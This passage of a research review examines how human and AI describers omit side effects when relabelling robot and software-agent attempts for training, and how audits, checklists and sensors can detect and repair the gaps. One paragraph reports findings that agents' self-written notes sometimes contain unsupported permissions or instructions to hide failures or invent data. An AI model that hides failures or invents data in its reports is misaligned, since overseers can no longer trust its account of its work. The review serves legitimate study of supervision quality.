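*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* uses a model describer while the robot is still practising. Its method, LfH, builds on GRPO, an algorithm in which the robot attempts the same request several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the robot learns nothing. LfH then gives the group a second request that at least one of the attempts may already have fulfilled.

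The table lists the steps of LfH. The last column is an inference from the procedure and the prompts, not something the researchers measured.

| Step | What LfH does | What the descriptions can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a group | Takes groups of eight attempts with fewer than seven successes | Side effects in groups that nearly always succeed |
| Choose an attempt | Picks one failed attempt at random | Anything that happened only in the other seven |
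| Drop accidental motion | Asks a VLM whether the gripper's fingers visibly touched an object, and discards the attempt if not | A vase that the robot's elbow hit, or one that it carefully avoided |
| Describe the attempt | Gives the VLM a list of the scene's objects and asks for one instruction of under 20 words, using short, generic names | Speed and force, and the difference between a black bowl and a white one |
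| Share the description | Asks the same VLM whether each attempt in the group fulfilled the new instruction | Any effect that the instruction doesn't mention |

The method has to use one description for all eight attempts because GRPO compares their scores, and scores for different instructions wouldn't be comparable. The VLM can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", which count as 1, 0 and 0.5.

Suppose the robot puts the cup on the shelf, as asked, but also nudges the vase. LfH describes only failed attempts, so it will never describe this nudge. Even in a failed attempt, the prompt directs the VLM to what the gripper touched, where it moved and how the objects ended up, which is close to the emphasis on outcomes in human descriptions.

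The VLM may well detect that the vase moved, because it has to list each object that moved before giving its verdict on an attempt. But the training program keeps only the verdict, so recording a nudge in the list has no effect on the robot.

Removing the object list, the option to answer "Nothing" or the option to answer "unsure" reduced the gains. Without the list, the labels were less consistent, and without "Nothing", idle attempts became false examples of success. Limiting what the describer can write reduces its slips but probably makes it omit more.

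In simulation, LfH took 6 training steps to reach the plateau that ordinary GRPO reached in about 30, averaged over four runs. On a real robot arm that had to put a green container in a bowl, LfH raised the success rate from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO, though each method had only one training run.

Another test gives good evidence that the content of the descriptions matters. When the researchers shuffled the instructions between groups and left the movements and rewards unchanged, success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to zero. But the robot also earned a true reward for the original request throughout training, so these results don't show that the descriptions would be enough on their own.

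### Summaries of what software agents did

Agents that work on a computer leave a written record, so their describers don't have to interpret video, but they still have to shorten the record. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) relabel failed runs in three stages. A language model summarises the run, including the agent's key decisions and the point where it went wrong. The model then writes a new task that fits the summary, and the agent attempts that task from the beginning. About half of the failed runs become successes this way.

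BREW turns lessons from successes and failures into written guides for the agent to consult later, rather than retraining it. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, relabelling raised success from 56.8% to 61.7% with one combination of models and from 65.8% to 68.3% with another. This took only about ten relabelled runs.

Salience affects the new task twice here, because the task is based on the summary, not the full record. If the agent changed a security setting while exporting a document and the summary leaves that out, the new task can't include it. The fresh attempt provides a check that ADEL lacks, since a badly described task may well fail. But this check can miss the omission, because an agent can export the document successfully whether or not it changes the setting.

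Other methods have similar gaps. *AgentHER* offers a free, rule-based way to list what a run achieved, which skips error messages and cuts the remaining observations to 200 characters each. This could remove a warning that the agent has deleted a file. *AgentHER* also has a version that uses a language model, but both versions require descriptions only to be true, not complete. The summary prompt in *GenMem* (2026) requests a numbered list of steps and singles out those that "most affected the final answer". Side effects often don't affect the answer, so the summary could overlook them.

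*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measures mistakes in the summaries written by AI systems that research a question by reading documents. In one system, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents contained mistakes, compared with 62.0% of the summaries that covered all the documents for a query. Descriptions of long executions may be similarly prone to mistakes, though nobody has shown this for robots.

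*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looks at notes that agents write to themselves to continue a long task. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the notes contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. AI readers checked only the notes that a rule had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. The paper also cites OpenAI's figures for notes that contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data, which were 2.15% for one model in training and 0.27% for another. An agent that describes its own work may therefore leave things out for reasons unrelated to salience.

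All of these percentages count false or added statements, so they don't give a mention rate. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that comes closer to measuring one. A model compares an agent's message with the full record of its work and lists the errors, the key results the message leaves out, and the problems it hides or plays down. This could be used to estimate m for software agents. But the tool looks for results that the user "needed", so the model has to recognise that somebody would care about the security setting.

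### What a model describer changes

The clearest advantage of AI describers is their low cost. *AgentHER* processed 3,000 failed runs for $2.98, or about $1.40 per thousand accepted descriptions, whereas people described only 3.5% of DIAL's recordings. At that price, a model can describe every attempt several times, answering a different question each time, as Flamingo did for names and colours.

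A model that sees each attempt separately can also work through the same long checklist every time, without getting used to problems like a scraped door frame, as people may. This is inferred from how these systems work, because none of the experiments in this section gave people and models the same attempts and counted what each left out.

A model that words things consistently also produces fewer split labels. But its words may differ from those of its users. If it always writes "discard" and they say "bin it", the agent still has to learn that the two mean the same thing.

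Someone also has to choose what goes on the checklist. LfH's prompt asks about the gripper's fingers because its designers thought contact was what mattered. The engineer's attention replaces the describer's, so an effect the engineer didn't anticipate is missing from every description rather than most. If the prompt leaves the choice to the model, the model relies on what it learned from human text, which rarely mentions the kinds of information that Kamath and colleagues looked for.

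#### When the unusual becomes usual

Models also have a bias opposite to a human one. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. Across seven kinds of image, the models counted correctly only 17.05% of the time on average, apparently because they relied on what they knew about the normal version. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings had prompted the usual answer. With longer reasoning, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined.

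People who notice something odd tend to mention it, as the adults did when the man watered his plants with a hat. A VLM may instead label the hat a watering can, because people usually water plants with one. This false label would be worse for the agent than an omission.

Suppose a robot waters the plants 80 times with a can and 20 times with a hat, and a model describer always names an instrument but recognises the hat only a fifth of the time, writing "can" otherwise. It writes "can" 96 times, and 16 of those labels are wrong. An agent that reproduces these proportions will use the hat one time in six when asked to use the can. Human describers would mention the can less often but seldom confuse it with the hat. The recognition rate is invented, and Vo and colleagues tested counting and identification in still images, so we can only infer that descriptions of robots show the same bias.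 Newer models may also do better.

There is some evidence from a trained agent that AI describers rely on familiar categories. Sumers and colleagues told Flamingo what an imaginary user liked and had it label lifted objects as things he would like or hate. An agent trained on those labels chose correctly 76.7% of the time when the user liked food and disliked toys, but 64.2% when his tastes cut across those categories, with chance at 50%. Flamingo had examples for every object in both cases, so its labels were evidently more useful when the user's tastes followed familiar categories. One of LfH's labels may show a similar bias toward the familiar. After a robot tried to put a wine bottle in a bowl, the VLM described the robot as pouring out the wine, which is what people usually do with a bottle over a bowl.

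### Errors that look like agreement

Human describers usually differ in some of their mistakes, and an agent can tolerate independent errors if it has enough examples. A single model is more likely to repeat a mistake whenever the same situation occurs.

Suppose an AI describer labels 20 equally common behaviours and gets 5% of the labels wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, every behaviour gets the right label 95% of the time. If it instead mislabels one behaviour every time and the other 19 never, its overall accuracy is still 95%, but the agent never learns the right name for that behaviour. A random check of the labels would give about the same score in both cases.

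Asking the model again doesn't expose the problem, because it will probably give the same answer, which looks like confirmation. LfH runs this risk because one VLM both writes the new instruction and judges whether the robot fulfilled it. If the VLM mistakes a tilted bottle for pouring when it writes the instruction, it may make the same mistake when it checks.

*AgentHER* addresses the risk by requiring two separately trained models to accept each description. This check and a step that discards runs with serious reasoning errors together reduced the share of wrong descriptions from 5.9% to 2.9%. Agents trained on the resulting descriptions did about half a percentage point better than agents trained on descriptions that had passed two checks by the same model.

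A second model helps only where its errors differ from those of the first. Two models with different designs and training data are less likely to make the same slip, such as naming the wrong product. Omissions are harder to catch this way, because both models learned from text by people who tend to leave out the same things, and both are asked whether the description is true. Two independent judges can correctly accept "put the cup on the shelf" even if the agent also knocked a vase onto the floor.

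## How can missing or inconsistent descriptions be detected and repaired?

A team can find what descriptions leave out by asking describers different questions, estimating statistically what they skip, or measuring the execution another way. The evidence for the first two methods comes mostly from studies of patients, pictures and word games, so applying it to agents is an inference.

### Asking describers different questions

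Kamath and colleagues attribute part of what captions omit to the *question under discussion*, linguists' term for the question, spoken or not, that somebody is answering. Someone captioning a picture of a cat and a dog might focus on the cat after learning that its owner had just adopted it. Likewise, a vase the robot nudged isn't part of the answer to "what did the robot do?" New instructions changed what their caption writers mentioned, but the best figures on follow-up questions come from medicine, where researchers also rely on people to report side effects.

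*How experiences become data* found that patients in two trials of malaria and HIV drugs reported more problems when given a checklist than when asked a general question. In-depth interviews then revealed some problems that the checklist had missed. The study concludes that no workable checklist could cover everything that people forget or consider unimportant.

*Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events*, a table from a survey in the journal Survey Practice, gives numbers. Questions about four areas of care turned up 540 distinct adverse events. Questions about eleven symptoms and conditions then turned up another 300, and a last question about visits after discharge added five. *Four Care Domains Associated with Adverse Events* divides these events by area of care:

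| Area of care | Events from the first questions | Events added by later questions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing medicines | 52 | 4 | 8% |
| New medicines | 295 | 45 | 15% |
| Surgery | 141 | 151 | 107% |
| Tests | 52 | 25 | 48% |
| None of these | – | 80 | – |

Asking about consequences as well as causes more than doubled the number of events linked to surgery, and nerve damage alone accounted for 49 of the added events. Part of this gain may come from asking twice. Nobody knows how many events went unmentioned in response to every question, so these increases don't show what share of events people mention. A team collecting descriptions of a robot's actions could ask describers first what happened to the object the robot was handling, and then whether anything fell, spilled, shifted or scraped.

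Lists also help experts. In *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality*, physicians reported which checks they make before starting patients on TNF blockers, a type of drug. Only 50.4% of those who answered in their own words named every item on a short checklist, compared with 84.0% and 95.0% of those who chose from one of two lists. Some physicians may have ticked checks that they would forget in practice. A describer's answers are easier to verify because the team can compare them with the recording. In the 71 studies of nerve stimulation through the ear reviewed in *Development and feasibility testing of the taVNS adverse events questionnaire*, reports were also most detailed and comparable where researchers used structured questionnaires.

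These figures exclude the time spent on the questions. Asking twenty questions about each of 900 attempts would require 18,000 answers, so a team might use the full list only for a sample of attempts or have a model answer it. A single open question such as "what else changed?" takes less time but may add less. The survey's last question yielded 54 reports but only five new events, though the earlier questions may already have identified most of the others.

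Describers can also compare pictures taken before and after an attempt. A program that outlines the differences would help them overcome change blindness, but it couldn't show that a vase had wobbled and settled between the two pictures.

### Contrasting two executions

Adults mentioned ordinary instruments 22% of the time when they described one video, but 88% of the time when they had to tell two pictures apart. A team could likewise show describers two attempts, one with a nudge and one without, and ask for descriptions that distinguish the attempts.

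Models may also need to compare the items they describe. In *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019), a captioning model initially gave the same caption to all four pictures in a difficult set. The model in *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016) chose its descriptions by predicting how a listener would interpret them. People picked the right item significantly more often with these descriptions than with those from earlier methods.

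If nudges behaved like instruments, raising m from 0.22 to 0.88 would lower the share of nudges under the plain request from 38% to 9% after one round of training. But a contrast draws attention to both attempts. Suppose describers also wrote "without touching the vase" after 88% of the careful attempts. Of the 900 successful attempts in the cup-and-vase example, only 60 careful ones and 48 with a nudge would keep the plain sentence. Under the plain request, the agent would then nudge the vase 44% of the time, the same rate as if nobody had mentioned the vase.

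Storing every careful attempt under the plain sentence as well as the longer one restores the share to 9%. This requires treating "without touching the vase" differently from "and nudge the vase". The descriptions alone don't show that people don't want the nudge, so somebody has to make that judgment.

Showing describers a push beside a lift can also separate a merged label, because it gives them a reason to use both verbs. Another option is to show the same behaviour in several settings, as Nguyen and colleagues did with five pairs of words at a time. For example, a robot could push and lift a block again after a low barrier is placed on the table, so that the push fails and the lift succeeds. This takes more robot time, and somebody has to guess which setting will reveal the difference.

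### Separating what happened from what people mention

People may call a Vespa yellow but rarely say that a banana is. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, used this example to separate whether a feature is present from whether people would mention it. (This is Ishan Misra, not the Misra behind LORIL.) Applied to an execution e, the separation is

P(mentioned|e) = P(present|e) × P(mentioned|present, e)

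The last factor is the mention rate m, which can now differ between executions. This form assumes that describers never mention something that didn't happen. The full model also has a term for false mentions.

The image model has two outputs for each of 1,000 words: a presence output for whether the word applies to the image, and a mention output for whether a person would use it. Training compares only their combined prediction with the words that people wrote, so the model never receives a true label for presence. For the first half of training, the researchers fixed the mention output as if people mentioned everything present, and then let it change. The trained model can assign a high probability to a banana being yellow and a low probability to anyone saying so.

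They tested the models' predictions of presence on 73 kinds of object with complete labels, using *mean average precision*. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. An ordinary model trained on captions scored 63.7, the model with two outputs scored 66.8, and a model trained on complete labels scored 76.3. The second output closed about a quarter of the gap between training on captions and training on complete labels.

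The model worked better when the mention rate could vary with the picture. In a test on all 1,000 words, a fixed rate for each word raised the score only from 34.0 to 34.2, while a rate that depended on the picture raised it to 35.1. On photographs from the website Flickr, the score rose from 5.7 to 9.8. Both tests counted people's own words as the right answers, so they are weaker evidence that the model had learned what the pictures contained.

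Descriptions give an agent only the product of how often it does something and how often describers mention it when it does. If the robot nudges the vase in 44% of attempts and describers mention one nudge in ten, 4.4% of descriptions will mention a nudge. The figure would be the same if the robot nudged the vase in 4.4% of attempts and describers mentioned every nudge. The image model distinguishes between such explanations using its starting assumption and similarities between pictures, and either could point to the wrong one.

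### Learning from one label at a time

A description that mentions only one thing is like a picture with one label. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, started with fully labelled pictures, kept one correct label for each at random, and treated the rest as unknown. If a model ignored the unknown labels, it would do best by predicting that everything is always present. The simplest alternative is to treat them as absent, as IMAGINE does. This is usually correct when a picture contains only a few of the possible objects, but the remaining errors still do harm.

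ROLE, their strongest method in most tests of a simple classifier, estimates the missing labels during training and keeps the average number of labels per picture close to a figure the engineers supply. The table gives mean average precision for these classifiers.

| Pictures | Every label | One label, others treated as absent | One label, ROLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 20 kinds of object | 86.7 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
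| COCO, 80 kinds of object | 70.0 | 62.3 | 66.3 |
| NUS, 81 labels | 50.7 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| CUB, 312 attributes of birds | 29.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 |

One label per picture was nearly enough for VOC but far from enough for CUB, where the average picture has more than 30 true attributes. Even a model also trained on every attribute each bird lacked scored only 19.4. A robot's attempt is probably more like a CUB picture, since a describer could truthfully mention the object, the route, the speed, the force or anything the robot left alone.

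The method also needs some fully labelled pictures. Cole and colleagues calculated the average number of labels per picture from fully labelled training pictures and used a separate fully labelled set to choose the training settings.

Later methods reduced the gap further. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) derives an unbiased estimate of a model's error from single labels. *Pseudo Labels for Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, 2023) trains one model on single labels and uses its predictions as complete labels for a second. The second model performed nearly as well as one trained on real complete labels. But if people never give a label, the first model has no examples to learn it from.

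Cole and colleagues acknowledge that people don't choose labels at random. In *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, Arroyo, Perona and Cole (2023) tested what happens when more salient objects are more likely to be labelled. Favouring larger objects lowered the average score of four methods on COCO by 7.3 points. Favouring objects near the centre lowered it by 1.4 points, and favouring the kinds of object that people spot most often lowered it by about 3.1. One method scored 70.7 with random labels, about the same as a model with every label, but only 61.2 when the choice favoured large objects. Small objects still received some labels, so the test didn't cover the case of an effect that describers never mention.

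In *Rethinking Crowdsourcing Annotation* (2021), a model learned faster and performed better with salient labels than with randomly chosen ones. This doesn't show that people's omissions are harmless, because a program selected the salient labels while the model was learning, and 40% of all labels were available.

Inconsistent describers are hard to study when each execution has only one description, because methods such as Dawid–Skene compare several people's descriptions of the same event. *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis* (2021) estimates each person's errors from one label per item by also using the item's content. A similar method might detect that one describer writes "slow" for movements like those that others call "careful". It would need a short list of categories instead of free text, and it couldn't detect omissions that all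 describers share.

### Learning from what the speaker could have said

*Learning from omission* (McDowell and Goodman, 2019) uses the words that people leave out as evidence. In the paper's game, a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. If the speaker says "dark blue" for a colour that people have called "blue" in other rounds, the listener can infer that "blue" would probably have fitted another of the three colours too.

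The model calculates three probabilities for a target t and an utterance u:

l₀(t|u) ∝ L(u, t)

s₁(u|t) ∝ l₀(t|u)^α · p(u)

l₁(t|u) ∝ s₁(u|t)

Here L(u, t), which the model has to learn, measures how well the utterance u fits the target t. The listener l₀ takes words literally. The speaker s₁ prefers words that would lead l₀ to the target. The parameter α sets the strength of this preference, and p(u) reflects how common each utterance is. The listener l₁ assumes that the speaker is s₁. All targets are equally likely at the start.

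A model trained as the literal listener picked the right colour 86.7% of the time, even when it reasoned about the speaker during the test. Accuracy rose to 87.7% when the model also reasoned about the speaker during training. In a harder game with grids of nine coloured squares, the same change raised accuracy from 54.6% to 62.0%. The benefit on colours was larger with less training data. People scored about 90% on colours and 93% on grids.

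This reasoning can produce overconfidence when describers aren't trying to distinguish alternatives. Suppose a nudge and a careful attempt are equally likely, the two sentences about the cup are equally common, and α is 8, as in the experiments. The plain sentence fits both attempts, and the longer one fits only the nudge. On hearing the plain sentence, the listener l₁ would assign a 99.6% probability to the robot having left the vase alone, because a helpful speaker would have mentioned a nudge. If describers mention only one nudge in ten, the correct probability is 53%. The method therefore suits descriptions from a contrast task, where describers know the alternatives.

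Later work also favours explicit descriptions where possible. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszadi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) reports simulations in which explicit, literal language helped every learner, whether or not it reasoned about the speaker. Learners needed such reasoning when speakers relied on context. Naszadi and colleagues note that their vocabulary was small, and that considering every possible utterance is infeasible with a large one.

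*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) applies similar reasoning to infer what a speaker values. The learner also has to estimate how far ahead the speaker was thinking. If the learner assumes a long horizon when the speaker meant only the present choice, it may generalise too far.

### What an audit can reveal

Ordinary descriptions don't reveal the mention rate, so a team has to describe some executions exhaustively and compare the results. If the effect occurred in n of these executions, the standard error of the estimated mention rate is

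√(m(1 − m) / n)

With 200 nudges and m at 0.1, the standard error is about 0.02, so the true rate probably lies within two standard errors, between 0.06 and 0.14. Finding 200 nudges takes about 450 attempts if the robot nudges the vase in 4 of every 9, but about 4,000 if it nudges the vase in 1 of every 20.

An audit of this size can't distinguish an effect that describers rarely mention from one they never mention, and repeated training can't correct the latter. If m is 0.01, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 ordinary descriptions mentions the nudge.

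The audit also does not identify which executions had the effect when their descriptions omitted it. In the cup-and-vase example, describers mention 40 nudges in 900 attempts, so an audited mention rate m of 0.1 implies about 400 nudges in total. One standard error in m changes this estimate to about 330 or 510. But the other 860 attempts all have the same sentence, so the team cannot tell which to remove, and the agent would still nudge the vase 42% of the time.

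Lowering that share requires information about individual attempts, which even a precise estimate of m doesn't provide. An imperfect detector can help. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 80% of nudges and wrongly flags 10% of careful attempts. Discarding the flagged attempts would reduce the share to 14%.

An average mention rate can also hide important differences. If describers mention 18% of hard knocks and 2% of light touches, and the two are equally common, the average is still 10%. Auditors also miss events, and if they overlook the same nudges as ordinary describers, the estimate of m will be too high. Combining several auditors' reports helps only if the auditors miss different events.

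### Measuring effects without descriptions

A tracking camera or simulator can record how far the vase moved, regardless of what describers write. A program can use this measurement to correct the description or, if the agent learns from rewards, to subtract a penalty. The designer has to know in advance which objects to track, how much movement counts, and which changes would have happened without the robot. A penalty also needs a weight that reflects how bad a nudge is compared with failing to deliver the cup. A position tracker won't detect a crack, although a describer might mention one.

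Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, use measurements as labels. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Score each successful attempt with a formula, for example for speed or smoothness.
2. Divide the scores into four equal groups and give the agent each attempt's group number as an extra input.
3. Train the agent, then ask it to do the task at the highest level.
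4. Add the new successes to the data, recalculate all the groups and train again.

On a real robot carrying a tray of wine glasses, this reduced the tray's average tilt by 27% compared with ordinary imitation. The success rate rose from 30.7% to 42.0% over the rounds of training. People rarely mention the ordinary way an action is done, so careful carrying is worth measuring, though the designers had to choose tilt as the measure.

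Separate penalties worked less well in their experiments. On a simulated task called Square, they used a reinforcement-learning method called EXPO and gradually raised the weight of a penalty for jerky movement. When the weight went from zero to its highest value, success fell from 96% to 68% and measured jerkiness rose from 0.118 to 0.163. With another method, DSRL, a penalty for slowness raised success from 30% to 52%, but successful attempts took longer. These results cover only two algorithms and don't concern side effects, so a penalty for a side effect such as moving a vase might work better.

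Less detailed labels sometimes work better. Kang and colleagues compared one speed label for each whole attempt with labels for short segments. They based the segment labels on a window of eight steps on either side and adjusted them for the stage of the task. After ten rounds of training on Square, the agent with whole-attempt labels succeeded 84.3% of the time, the agent with both kinds 71.0%, and the agent with only segment labels 48.0%. The agent with only segment labels was also slower. Kang and colleagues suggest that an agent can improve its score on a segment without getting closer to finishing the task.

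This comparison used only one training run for each kind of label, and the labels were numbers rather than sentences, so it doesn't show that describing each step in words would do harm. But a team that divides its descriptions more finely should check whether the agent still completes the task.

### An audit procedure

A team could combine these methods as follows:

1. List the effects to check. Ask the people who will live or work with the robot what would bother them, and compare scenes before and after some attempts to find changes that nobody listed.
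2. Draw attempts at random, without looking at their descriptions, until about 200 include each important effect. If a sensor has to find the rare ones, the result covers only what that sensor can detect.
3. Have at least two people describe each attempt freely, then answer a checklist organised by object and by kind of change. Check everything that either person reports against the recording.
4. Compare the results with the ordinary descriptions. Calculate the mention rate, its standard error and the rate of false mentions, separating mild effects from severe ones and one describer from another. Also list the words that describers use for each behaviour, to find merged and split labels.
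5. Choose a repair that fits the cause. If describers see an effect but don't mention it, change the question. If they can't see it, add a camera or a sensor. If they use one sentence for two behaviours, show them contrasting pairs.
6. Train one agent on the original descriptions and another on the repaired ones, using the same executions. Count how often each causes the effect under the plain request, and use a counterfactual instruction test to check whether the new wording changes what the agent does.
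7. Repeat the audit when the agent's behaviour, the describers or the instructions change, since the old mention rate may no longer apply.
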